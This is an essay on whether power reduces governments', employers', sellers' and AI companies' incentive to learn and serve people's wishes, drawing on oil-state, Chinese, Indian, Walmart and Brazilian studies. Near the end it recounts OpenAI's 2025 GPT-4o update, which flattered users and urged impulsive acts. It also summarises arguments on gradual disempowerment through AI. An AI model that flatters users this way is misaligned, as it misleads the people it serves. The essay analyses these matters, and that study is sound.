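If oil money lets a government neglect its people, losing that money should make it neglect them less. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the average for the group. Fifteen years after it, the scores were about 9 percentage points above that trend. The rise was about 13 points among countries whose production peaked after 1980, and about 20 among the six of those that produced the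 most oil per person, but these groups are too small to compare with much confidence.

Other changes fit the rentier explanation. Ten years after the peak, government revenue had fallen by about 10% of national income. Pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive. Government violence stayed level for most of the first decade, then fell sharply.

Two things limit what we can infer from the study. First, its main comparison is with other oil producers, and the countries that peaked after 1980 did less well when compared with countries without oil. They had been falling behind those countries until the peak, and then more or less stopped falling behind. Second, a government that runs short of money struggles to pay its soldiers, so it may give way to protesters because it can no longer stop them, whether or not it needs their taxes.

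None of these studies measures what governments know. The democracy score used by Andersen and colleagues combines fair elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. These give a government ways to learn what people want, but a government could ignore most of what it hears through them, or learn a lot without them by running good secret surveys. A more direct test would compare how often governments carried out censuses and household surveys before and after they found oil, and whether the questions changed.

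### What gets an official to answer

Studies of whole countries can't easily separate a government's need for its people from its fear of them. An experiment can vary one kind of leverage and hold everything else constant. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, did this by writing to 2,103 Chinese county governments through their public web forums. In each letter, an invented man asked for help getting Dibao, a cash benefit for poor households. He and his wife had lost their jobs, and he had a sick mother and a son at school.

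Some counties received only this request. In others, chosen at random, the letter also hinted that the man and others in his position would work out what they could do together, warned that he would have to report the problem to higher officials, or mentioned that he was a long-standing and loyal member of the Communist Party.

| Added to the request | Counties that replied | Counties that replied publicly |
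|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 21% |
| Hint of collective action | about 42% | about 31% |
| Threat to tell higher officials | about 40% | about 26% |
| Claim of party loyalty | about 36% | about 25% |

Both threats clearly raised the chance of a reply, by similar amounts. The effect of claiming loyalty was small enough to be due to chance. Only the hint of collective action clearly raised the number of public replies, perhaps because officials wanted other people with the same grievance to see that they had answered.

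Every letter made the same request, so the experiment tests whether leverage makes officials more attentive to a request they already understand. It doesn't test responsiveness in the sense of whether officials' actions change when citizens' preferences do. The replies only provided information, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether real applicants would have received the benefit. Even so, nearly a third of counties replied to a letter that contained no threat. Routine, professional pride or the county's rules for judging staff may explain those replies, and all of these could persist for some time after citizens lost their leverage.

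The threat to tell higher officials works much like the dictator's newspaper. Senior officials can't watch every county, so they can use citizens' complaints to check on the officials below them. Citizens have leverage over county officials because senior officials want to hear those complaints. If senior officials could monitor counties without them, citizens would lose that leverage, even if county officials still feared protest.

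County leaders also take these forums seriously as a source of information, and their offices typically send them regular summaries of the complaints. About 85% of the forums let anyone read earlier posts and replies, but fewer than 5% published new posts without reviewing them first. A county can therefore learn about a grievance before deciding whether other citizens can see it. The forums give the county some of the information a free press would provide, with less of the risk that a free press poses to the dictator in Egorov and colleagues' model.

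### Knowing about a famine and acting on it

Officials in India had detailed instructions for recognising a famine long before voters could punish them for ignoring one. After 1880, the British administration introduced codes that instructed local officials to watch for warning signs such as falling harvests and rising food prices. Major famines still followed in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943. Besley and Burgess (2002) note in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* that the guidelines did not guarantee early or energetic relief.

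They model what elections and newspapers can add. A flood or drought hits some of a state's poorer citizens, and a politician decides how much effort to put into helping them. Some politicians always help because they care, some never help, and the rest help only if it improves their chances of re-election. Voters can't tell these types apart, but those who learn that the politician helped can rule out the type that never helps, so they vote for him.

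The calculating politician keeps working harder until the extra chance of re-election is no longer worth the extra effort. Suppose poorer citizens are 40% of the population and 60% of them vote, while support for him among everyone else is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If news of his relief work reaches another 10% of the poorer citizens, his chance of winning rises by 4 percentage points. If only 30% of the poorer citizens vote, his chance rises by 2 points. More newspapers strengthen his incentive because the same effort reaches more voters.

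In the model, a self-interested politician makes no extra effort if he is certain to win or certain to lose, because it can't change the result. He also stops making an effort in his second term, his last, much as some language models stopped cooperating in the final round. Only politicians who care keep helping. A ruler can therefore lose his reason to act even though people need help as much as before and he knows exactly what they need.

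Besley and Burgess tested the model on 16 Indian states between 1958 and 1992. In a state with typical newspaper circulation, a 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% increase in government food distribution. In a state with higher circulation than three quarters of the others, the increase was 2.28%. State governments also responded more strongly to shortages where turnout was higher and elections were closer. They distributed about 15% more food in election years and the years just before.

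The relationship held only for newspapers in regional languages, and not for those in English or Hindi, which were less likely to cover local events or to reach the people who depended on relief. If newspapers were simply more common in states with better government or more social progress, the relationship ought to have appeared for all three groups. State income made no clear difference. Besley and Burgess also used the ownership of newspapers to isolate differences in circulation that were unlikely to come from good government, and the relationship still held. This is good evidence for a study without random assignment, though it can't rule out every other explanation.

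The newspapers in this study mainly carried news from the government to the voters. State officials already had harvest figures and could see a flood. The newspapers made it politically riskier to neglect the people affected, so the Indian evidence supports a link between leverage and action much more than a link between leverage and knowledge.

### Elected officials who don't look

Politicians may pass up information about what voters think even when they need their votes. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offered 2,346 state legislators free access to a website with estimates of opinion in their own districts on issues such as abortion, the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers. Despite repeated invitations, 11% of the legislators opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second.

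Those who did look were no better at estimating what their constituents thought. In the first experiment, their guesses were off by an average of about 18 percentage points, the same as those of legislators who had seen no figures. Fewer than 60 people both opened the site and answered the later survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement, and the finding that few opened the site is firmer.

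Busy people ignore most unexpected emails, and a legislator may have trusted her own contacts more than an unfamiliar website. She may also have thought her seat depended on her party's voters, donors and local activists rather than on the average opinion of the district. Kalla and Porter did not vary how secure the seats were, so their result doesn't show that power made these legislators incurious. It does show that depending on voters isn't enough to make politicians study them.

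Butler and Nickerson got a different result with a narrower question. In 2008 they surveyed people in New Mexico about a proposed one-off tax rebate and sent the district results to some of the state's legislators. Those legislators then voted more in line with their districts than the ones who received nothing. They had a particular vote coming up, on a subject where party loyalties were probably weak. In the terms of the hiring model, the information had a high value because it could change a decision.

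Politicians may also learn more about some citizens than others. Pereira's *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* compares Swedish members of parliament's beliefs about voters with surveys of voters. The politicians' beliefs matched the preferences of privileged voters more closely than those of other voters, and leaned towards the politicians' own opinions. Pereira attributes this to politicians' unequal contact with different groups and their tendency to assume that voters agree with them.

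We would expect this pattern if politicians learned most about the people they needed most, but it could also arise without any such calculation, because well-off people write more letters and move in the same circles as politicians. An AI that reads everyone's messages might have less of this bias than a member of parliament, but it might reproduce the bias if well-off people used it most.

### A ruler who profits from other people's work

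Power can also give rulers a reason to look after people, unlike in most of the cases so far. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A bandit who moves from village to village takes all he can because he won't be there for the next harvest. If he controls one territory and expects to keep it, he does better by taking a regular share and leaving people a reason to plant. He will also protect them from other bandits, since he profits from what they grow.

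McGuire and Olson put this into mathematical form in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). Their ruler cares only about his own income, and he chooses a tax rate and how much to spend on things like roads and courts. Suppose people would produce 100 units untaxed, and 1 unit less for each percentage point of tax. At a rate of 80%, they produce 20 units and he collects 16. At 50%, they produce 50 and he collects 25, the most he can get, so self-interest keeps him from taxing more.

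The same share determines what he will build. At a tax rate of 50%, he receives half of any extra output, so he will pay for a road only if it adds more than twice its cost. He won't build many of the roads that would benefit his subjects, but to choose the ones he does build, he needs to know which would make people more productive. A ruler who feels secure has more reason to find out, because he expects to collect the returns for longer. Security is a form of power, so in this case having more power strengthens the incentive to learn.

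The argument depends on the ruler living off what his subjects produce. To see what happens when he no longer does, suppose that a district needs either a road or a canal, and he doesn't know which. Either would cost him 3 units, but only the right one would raise the district's output, by 10%. This example is not part of McGuire and Olson's model.

| What people in the district produce | Ruler's gain if he knows what they need | Ruler's gain if he doesn't know | Value of knowing |
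|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an output of 100, the right project costs 3 units and brings in 5 in tax, which leaves him 2 ahead. If he has to guess, he can expect only 2.5 units of tax, so he builds nothing. Once machines elsewhere have taken over some of the work and the district produces only 60, even the right project brings in just the 3 units it costs. He would then have no use for the knowledge even if it were free. Cheaper projects would stay worthwhile for longer, but he can lose his reason to learn well before people stop producing.

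The stationary bandit's reason for restraint weakens too. He left people half of their output because they would otherwise have produced less. If he lives on the output of machines, he loses little by taking more from people, so he has much the same incentive as the wandering bandit, however long he stays. He will still build infrastructure, but he will put power lines for the machines ahead of schools.

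Like the AI that had no use for its technicians' views about the river, a ruler who taxes output has no reason to learn about his subjects' religion unless neglecting it would make them work less or rebel.

McGuire and Olson found that a ruling majority behaves better than a lone autocrat because its members also earn income in the economy they tax. If taxes reduce output, the members lose wages and profits as well as revenue. This restraint could last after people lost their jobs if most citizens owned part of the AI economy, but not if they lived only on what the government chose to give them.

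### From oil to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It notes that governments, economies and cultures have always needed people to run them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate if it treats them badly enough. If AI takes over their work, people may keep their votes and legal rights but lose much of their practical power to make the government respect them.

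This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone. A tax office automates to save money, and an army automates because its rivals have. Each decision can be sensible on its own. The changes may also reinforce one another. Companies that earn money from AI may spend it lobbying for rules that favour further automation, while citizens with less income have fewer means to oppose those rules.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the comparison with oil more directly in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states and companies invest in people's education and health largely because they profit from people's work. If their income came from AI instead, they would have as little reason to invest as a ruler with an oil field. Drago and Laine's proposed remedies include stronger democratic institutions and AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them.

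Both arguments predict that powerful institutions will respond less to what people want, but neither requires those institutions to know less. A state that had automated its offices might hold far more information about its citizens than any earlier government and be better at predicting when they would protest. Evidence from Chinese counties suggests that officials have good reason to want such predictions.

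The comparison with oil may understate the danger. Oil replaces taxes, but an oil-rich ruler still needs people to staff his ministries and police his streets, and rulers have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. AI could eventually replace the soldiers as well as the taxpayers. Oil also runs out, which is why the 36 countries that passed their peak came to depend more on their people again, but an economy run by AI might never reach that point.

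### Norway, pensioners and who gets the money

The obvious objection is Norway, which found a large oil field in 1969, became very rich and remained a democracy. But it had given all adult men and women the vote by 1913, and its parties, courts and newspapers were established long before the oil money arrived. Denmark, another oil producer, had the highest democracy score in the sample studied by Andersen and colleagues. Egorov and colleagues found that oil is not associated with a less free press in mature democracies, which suggests that Norway and Denmark are not isolated exceptions.

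Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can protect a country, as Norway's did. But Norway still needed its people to pay taxes on their earnings and to work as teachers, judges and soldiers. Its experience is good evidence that democratic institutions can withstand a windfall, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if the government could manage without nearly everyone.

Most pensioners in rich democracies no longer work, yet politicians take great care not to offend them because they vote in large numbers. A group can therefore have leverage without working. This seems the strongest reason to doubt that governments must lose interest in people whose work they no longer need.

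How well the vote protects people who don't work depends on whether anyone will enforce the result. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because officials, judges and soldiers would refuse orders to keep him there. If AI systems that obeyed him did their jobs, he could lose and there might be nobody to make him leave. Rulers have sometimes extended the vote to make their promises harder to break, but this works only while the vote is hard to override. Pensioners also have working children and grandchildren who would object if they were mistreated, while a population in which nobody worked would have no such allies.

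Who would receive the income from AI also matters. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil harmed democracy mainly after governments took the profits from foreign companies. Private companies currently develop the leading AI systems, so a government has to tax those companies, their workers or their customers to get a share. That gives it less independence than a nationalised oil industry would. But it might come to depend on a handful of companies, which still need users, instead of millions of taxpayers. It would then have more reason to study what those companies want than what its citizens want.

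The disagreement over Norway is about whether elections, courts and officials who might refuse an order keep working once people's labour is no longer needed. Mohseni's bargaining model can't settle this because it includes none of them. The record of oil states can't settle it either, because every one of them has needed at least some of its people to govern the rest.

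## Do employers and sellers with market power know and serve people less well?

Unlike an oil-rich ruler, a firm with market power still needs people. The only hospital in a town can't treat patients without nurses, but it has the advantage because they have few other places to work and it can set the terms. Economists have studied such firms for nearly a century, and their work shows what the stronger side tries to learn about people it needs but can dictate terms to.

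### How an employer with market power sets pay

Joan Robinson introduced the term monopsony in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933) for a market with a single buyer. The textbook case is the only employer in an isolated town. Alan Manning argued in *Monopsony in Motion* (2003) that ordinary employers have some monopsony power, even in cities with many other firms. Finding another job takes time, and jobs differ in ways such as location and hours. An employer that cuts pay slightly therefore loses only some of its workers, and gradually.

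Suppose each worker adds m units a day to what the employer earns, which economists call the worker's marginal product, and everyone gets the same wage w. Let ε be the percentage by which the workforce shrinks when pay falls by 1%. If the employer has N workers and raises pay by 1%, it pays its existing workers an extra 0.01wN. It also attracts 0.01εN new workers, each of whom brings in a profit of m − w. At the best wage, the cost of the rise equals the gain from it, so w = ε(m − w), or

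w = m × ε/(1 + ε).

The employer pays 80% of the marginal product when ε is 4 and 50% when ε is 1. If every worker would leave at the slightest pay cut, ε would be infinite and the wage would equal the whole marginal product.

In the hiring model, the AI that didn't know the technicians' minimum followed this formula. Every minimum was equally likely, so an offer 1% higher was 1% more likely to succeed. That made ε equal to 1, so the AI offered half of what the technicians' help was worth.

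To use the formula, an employer needs to know how many people would leave if it paid a little less, which it might be able to estimate from old payroll records. It doesn't need to know why the others would stay, or how much a pay cut would hurt them.

### Noise, respect and other working conditions

Bad conditions drive workers away much as low pay does. Suppose an employer has 100 technicians, each with a marginal product of 100 units a day, and noise in the server hall bothers each of them as much as a pay cut of 4 units a day. If ε is 4 and the wage is 80, the noise is like a 5% pay cut, so about 20 technicians leave and the employer loses 20 units of profit on each. If ε is 1 and the wage is 50, the noise is like an 8% pay cut, so only about 8 leave, but the employer loses 50 units of profit on each. The employer loses about 400 units a day in either case.

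So market power alone need not weaken an employer's reason to learn about a problem that bothers all its workers equally. Dube, Naidu and Reich (2022) reach a similar result in *Power and Dignity in the Low-Wage Labor Market*. In their basic model, where workers share the same tastes, a monopsonist offers jobs worth too little overall but combines pay and conditions efficiently.

They also measured what workers at Walmart, the largest employer in the United States, want from a job. They recruited workers through Facebook advertisements and collected about 10,000 surveys in 2019 and 2020. Each survey described imaginary job offers with randomly chosen pay and conditions, and asked whether the worker would leave their job for them. Four of the conditions concerned dignity at work: being able to express oneself, having helpful co-workers, having a respectful supervisor, and having a supervisor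 who treats everyone fairly.

Workers valued a typical difference in dignity between their jobs (one standard deviation) at 6–8% of pay. They valued going from the lowest to the highest score on all four questions as much as a 20% raise. They most wanted more hours, and on average they placed little value on controlling their schedules, which an outsider might not have guessed.

Dube and colleagues estimate that ε is about 4.6 for Walmart. If we ignore working conditions, the formula puts pay at about 82% of marginal product. The estimate relies on what people said they would do, although workers who said they would leave were also more likely to click on a link to real vacancies when the pay was higher.

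In 2018, Walmart began paying at least $11 an hour nationwide, which raised the lowest wages most in states where pay was low. In a perfectly competitive labour market, worse conditions would have offset the higher pay. Dube and colleagues found no sign of this and ruled out an offset of more than a fifth of the pay gain. The jobs could therefore become better overall, as we would expect if Walmart had market power.

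Three academics learned all this from an online survey, so cost is unlikely to have stopped Walmart from learning it too. A large employer that neglects its workers' dignity may still know that they value it.

### The buyer who is about to leave

Workers often differ in what they want, as do customers, so it matters whose wishes a firm follows. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence showed that a monopolist charging everyone the same price chooses quality to suit the buyer who is closest to leaving, not the average buyer. The monopolist can raise the price for an improvement only by what the improvement is worth to that buyer, because a larger increase would drive the buyer away.

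Suppose ten people subscribe to a service that costs nothing to run. Nine loyal users would pay up to 105 a year for it, and the tenth would pay up to 100. A new feature would cost 10 in total. It would be worth 5 to each loyal user and nothing to the tenth.

| Seller's choice | Price | Subscribers | Income after paying for the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feature, keep everyone | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
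| No feature, lose the tenth user | 105 | 9 | 945 |
| Feature, keep everyone | 100 | 10 | 990 |
| Feature, lose the tenth user | 110 | 9 | 980 |

The feature is worth 45 and costs 10, but the seller earns most without it.

The same seller might build a feature that is useless to nearly everyone. Suppose it also costs 10, but is worth 2 to the tenth user and nothing to the others. The seller can now charge all ten users 102, which brings in an extra 20, so it gains 10 from a feature that costs five times what it is worth.

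Spence argued that this happens because prices don't show how much quality is worth to buyers who would stay anyway. The loyal users subscribe with or without the feature, so the seller can't learn from its sales that they want it. It could ask them, but it has no use for the answer while it charges everyone the same price. A regulator setting the right quality would have to find out how much the improvement was worth to the average buyer.

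Competition would give the loyal users more influence. If a rival offered the service with the feature for 100, all nine would gain by switching, so the original seller would have to take account of what they wanted.

In a related model, Sibly finds that a firm that can't charge different groups different prices shifts quality towards whichever type of customer dominates its decisions. Economists have also applied Spence's argument to businesses such as newspapers, which serve both readers and advertisers. Tan and Wright (2018), in *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*, warn that some well-known formulas from that work describe only the incentive to change a price slightly, and that the total distortion can be very different. Judging how badly a monopolist serves people overall from Spence's result alone would be just as risky.

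Dube and colleagues apply the argument to jobs. In their model, if workers differ in how much they value good conditions, those closest to leaving value them least, so the employer spends too little on conditions compared with pay. It is unclear how much this matters at Walmart. The survey there found no significant differences in how much workers valued dignity, but each person answered questions about only a few job offers, so the survey could have missed such differences.

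### When Brazilian unions bargained for women

Spence's reasoning implies that an employer won't offer childcare or longer maternity leave if the workers it might lose don't want them enough. In *Collective Bargaining for Women*, Corradini, Lagos and Sharma (2023) tested a different explanation, that working conditions depend on the priorities of the few people who negotiate them.

In 2015 the CUT, Brazil's largest union federation, reserved half the seats on its national and state boards for women. It also adopted a bargaining plan that included 14 pages on gender equality at work. Brazilian workers and employers can't choose their union because industry and location determine it, so Corradini and colleagues could compare workplaces with CUT-affiliated unions to those with other unions, before and after the change. They used more than 211,000 agreements between unions and individual firms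 from 2012 to 2017.

The researchers inferred women's preferences from where women chose to work. If women tend to leave one employer for another, they probably prefer the second. The researchers looked for the kinds of clause that were more strongly associated with women's preferences than with men's. Women favoured leave, childcare payments and job protection for mothers, while men favoured profit sharing, hazard pay and safety equipment.

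| Outcome | Change at workplaces with CUT unions, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Clauses that women particularly value | Up 19% |
| Share of mothers taking more than the legal 120 days of leave | Up 14% |
| Women's share of managers | Up 2% |
| Women staying with their employer | Up 1.8 percentage points |
| Men staying with their employer | Up 1.0 percentage point |
| Wages, employment and profits | No detectable fall |

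The wage estimates rule out a fall of more than about 1.3% for new workers or 0.8% for established ones. The evidence on profits is weaker because only some of the firms reported them, but workplaces with CUT unions were no more likely to close.

The CUT had changed what its unions asked for without giving them any obvious new power over employers, so the results suggest that employers could have met some of these wishes earlier at little or no net cost. Corradini and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of the paper that bargaining had been inefficient before 2015. The published version also reports less turnover and absenteeism, which would help explain how firms could afford the improvements.

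Men might have lost something that the researchers didn't measure, but they also became more likely to stay. A more plausible explanation is that the unions had been poor at passing on what women wanted, or that neither side had thought seriously about it. The study doesn't show whether the union or the employer was more to blame. Conditions improved most where women were a minority of the workers or of the union's leaders, so the unmet wishes mainly belonged to people with little say.

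These employers apparently failed to learn what their workers wanted, even though they could have used that knowledge to keep staff. This complicates the economic account of learning. An AI that could easily study every worker might notice such wishes sooner than a human negotiator.

Workers' bargaining power still affects their working conditions. *The Value of Worker Rights in Collective Bargaining* (Arold, Ash and colleagues, 2025) found that when workers' outside options improved, a larger share of the clauses in union contracts concerned worker rights.

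### Exit, voice and the lazy monopolist

When a firm's service gets worse, its customers can leave or complain. Albert Hirschman called these exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A firm that loses customers learns that something is wrong, and it can learn what to fix from complaints. Loyal customers are slower to leave, so they have more reason to complain.

Hirschman was puzzled that the Nigerian railways served their customers badly even though they competed with lorries. He suggested that the lorries contributed to the bad service because the customers who minded delays most could switch to them, leaving fewer people to complain to the railways. The railways could do without the lost income because they had public money.

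Hirschman called this kind of firm a lazy monopolist, one that prefers a quiet life to maximum profit. It is glad to lose its most demanding customers. A little competition can then be worse than none for the customers who remain, because it draws away the people who would have complained on everyone's behalf.

Spence's monopolist tries to please the buyer who is about to leave, while Hirschman's is happy to let that buyer go. Their motives differ, since Spence's monopolist wants profit, but they may also be losing different buyers. A price rise first drives away the buyers who value the product least compared with its price, whereas a fall in quality may first drive away those who value quality most and will pay more to get it elsewhere.

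Complaints also work better if the firm would suffer from losing the people who make them. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* assumes that speaking up earns people a share of what is gained by preventing them from leaving. If the organisation would lose nothing when they left, there would be no such gain to share.

Some evidence suggests that market power doesn't make firms stop listening to customers. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, studied tweets to major US airlines. Customers tweeted more when flights were late, especially in markets where the airline operated a large share of the flights. The airlines were also more likely to reply to customers in those markets. As in the noise example, this may be because a firm with little competition earns more from each customer and so has more to lose by driving one away. But answering a complaint is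 much cheaper than running flights on time, so the replies don't show that these airlines served people better.

Firms may also have a financial reason to discourage workers from speaking up. At Walmart, workers whose jobs gave them more dignity were less likely to leave for better pay, but more likely to use a better offer to ask for a raise. Dube and colleagues suggest that, to avoid such requests, employers may provide less dignity than they otherwise would.

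### Charging each person a different price

Spence's result depends on everyone paying the same price. Suppose the seller of the subscription service can instead charge each user the most they would pay. Without the feature, the seller takes in 1,045. With it, the seller charges each loyal user 110 and the tenth user 100, which leaves 1,080 after the feature's cost. So the seller now builds the feature, and it gains from knowing what every user values, including those who would never leave.

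The users are worse off, though. When everyone paid 100, each loyal user got a service worth 105 and so gained 5. Now they get a better service but pay its full value to them. The seller's and users' combined gains rise from 1,045 to 1,080, but the users' gains fall from 45 to zero. An employer that sets each worker's pay separately can keep the gains in the same way, as the AI did when it knew the technicians' minimum.

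Sellers seldom know exactly what each person would pay, so they often offer several versions and let customers choose. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) models a seller who shows every buyer the same list of qualities and prices but designs the items for different types of customer.

This can lead a seller to make a product worse on purpose. Suppose a keen customer would pay 100 for the full version of a program and 60 for a basic one, while a casual customer would pay 50 and 40. Both versions cost nothing to make. If the seller charges 40 for the basic version, the keen customer would gain 20 by buying it, so the seller can charge her at most 80 for the full version and takes in 120 in total. If the seller makes the basic version worse, so that it's worth only 30 to either customer, it can charge 30 for that version and 100 for the full one, and take in 130.

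In 1849, the French engineer Jules Dupuit argued that railway companies left third-class carriages without roofs to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third. Such a company knows that its poorer passengers want a roof, and it profits by not giving them one.

### Whose wishes are worth learning

A technician may hate the noise in the server hall but be unable to take another job because she looks after her mother nearby. If her employer pays all technicians the same, it loses nothing by ignoring her. It will attend to the noise only if the noise bothers people who might leave. If the employer sets each person's pay separately, it has a reason to learn that she would accept lower pay to work somewhere quiet. It also has a reason to find out about her mother, because it would then know how little it needs to offer her.

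A firm with market power therefore has most reason to learn what would make people leave, if it offers everyone the same terms. If it can offer each person different terms, it also has reason to learn what people unlikely to leave would pay or put up with. Either way, it needs to know how much something matters to people only insofar as that affects what they will pay, accept or do, so a poor customer's urgent need may be worth the same to it as a rich customer's whim. The Brazilian study suggests that it may also miss some wishes it could profitably meet.

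If AI makes it easier to predict what each person will accept, more firms may be able to set individual terms. Firms could then understand people with few alternatives much better and leave them worse off.

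## What reasons do AI companies have to represent their users accurately?

AI companies still need money, training data, skilled work and permission to build, all of which come from people. Each need gives a company a reason to learn what the people who can meet it want. But those people may not be the assistant's users, and what a user likes at the time may not be good for her.

### Who pays

Subscribers have leverage because they can cancel, but consumers account for a shrinking share of OpenAI's revenue. At the start of 2026, about 60% of its revenue came from consumers and 40% from businesses. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that businesses now brought in most of the revenue. The company hadn't expected the two to be level until the end of the year. Consumer revenue was still growing, but it rose 20% in July while business revenue rose 32%, according to IT之家's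 *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report.

Demand from businesses helped raise OpenAI's revenue by nearly 50%, to $10 billion, in the third quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, took in $16.8 billion that quarter, 45% more than in the previous one (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

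When a business buys an AI system for other people to use, the buyer and the users can want different things. An insurer that buys a chatbot to handle claims may want to settle them cheaply, while the claimants want to be paid in full. The AI company has reason to learn what the insurer wants, but it has reason to learn what the claimants want only if the insurer would lose something by annoying them.

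### Ratings and other training data

Companies trained early chatbots using people's judgments of which of two answers was better. Meta used more than a million such comparisons for Llama 2, released in 2023. Companies have also found substitutes for some of these judgments. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) still used people's judgments of which answers were more helpful, but had a language model judge which were less harmful, using a short list of principles. In 2025 DeepSeek trained an early version of its R1 model without human ratings, on problems whose answers a program could check, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. For everyday requests, DeepSeek still trained the finished model with a reward based on human preferences.

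People still do a lot of work on training data, but specialists now seem to do more of it. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. A lawyer who grades contracts teaches a model what a good contract looks like, but little about what most users want.

AI companies therefore depend less on the public's ratings to make their models more capable, but they still need those ratings to find out what people want. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether it does what the user had in mind. A model that stands in for human raters relies on what it learned from people earlier, so it may miss later changes in what they want.

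### Staff

The most sought-after researchers have far more leverage than any user. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Anthropic's employees will have their own votes on a few matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz points out that the employees and founders together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

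This leverage may not last. Mowshowitz describes AI that builds better AI as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without such AI. If the plan works, Anthropic will need its researchers less.

According to the filing, Anthropic also has a legal reason to consider its users. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects, which would include users. But under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, so the duty gives users no leverage of their own.

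### Permission to build

AI companies increasingly need public consent because they are building so much. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and expects the company to need more. This computing requires physical sites, and people who live nearby can sometimes refuse to allow them.

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The vote went against data centres on 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Voters were worried about electricity costs, land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*), and about pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been campaigning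 against for years (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

The votes counted the preferences of people who live near the data centre sites, whether or not they use AI, and most AI users had no say. Approval is probably a better guide to benefit here than in most of what AI companies measure, because residents have to live with the result, though they may misjudge how a data centre would affect their bills or taxes.

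But a company can learn little from a ballot about what would change people's minds. A resident who votes no may object to any data centre, or only to paying for its power lines. Some votes are about how to finance a project rather than whether to build it. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) describes two such referendums, due on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas, for which residents gathered 425 signatures each. They concern bonds of up to $50 billion and $5 billion for a data centre.

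A company that can build in many places doesn't need any particular town to agree. If it needs one site and ten towns decide independently, each with a 30% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 97%. If each has only a 5% chance, that falls to 40%. So the company has much more reason to find out what would win towns over when each town is very likely to refuse. The November results overstate how often an average town would refuse, because towns with strong opposition are more likely to hold such votes.

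### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added a signal for this update based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

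Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' reactions. It later said this was the wrong decision. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

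OpenAI measured its users' reactions and acted on them, but made the product worse for them because it mistook what they approved of for what would benefit them. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer, but the harm from hearing that a bad plan is brilliant may come weeks later, and the user may never connect it with the chatbot.

A company could make this mistake no matter how much it depended on its users. Depending on them more might even make the mistake more likely, if the users it most feared losing were the ones who enjoyed the flattery.

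### Bringing GPT-4o back, then retiring it

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users found the new model cold. Within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying users, as Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI then restored the model by default for every paid plan, and Altman promised plenty of notice before removing it again.

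Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had botched the launch of GPT-5 (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). He also said the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of the things they liked in GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). OpenAI missed this despite having plenty of data from hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users.

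Paying users' preferences were the ones that counted. OpenAI (2026) later said it had listened to some of its subscribers, who wanted more time to move their creative work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

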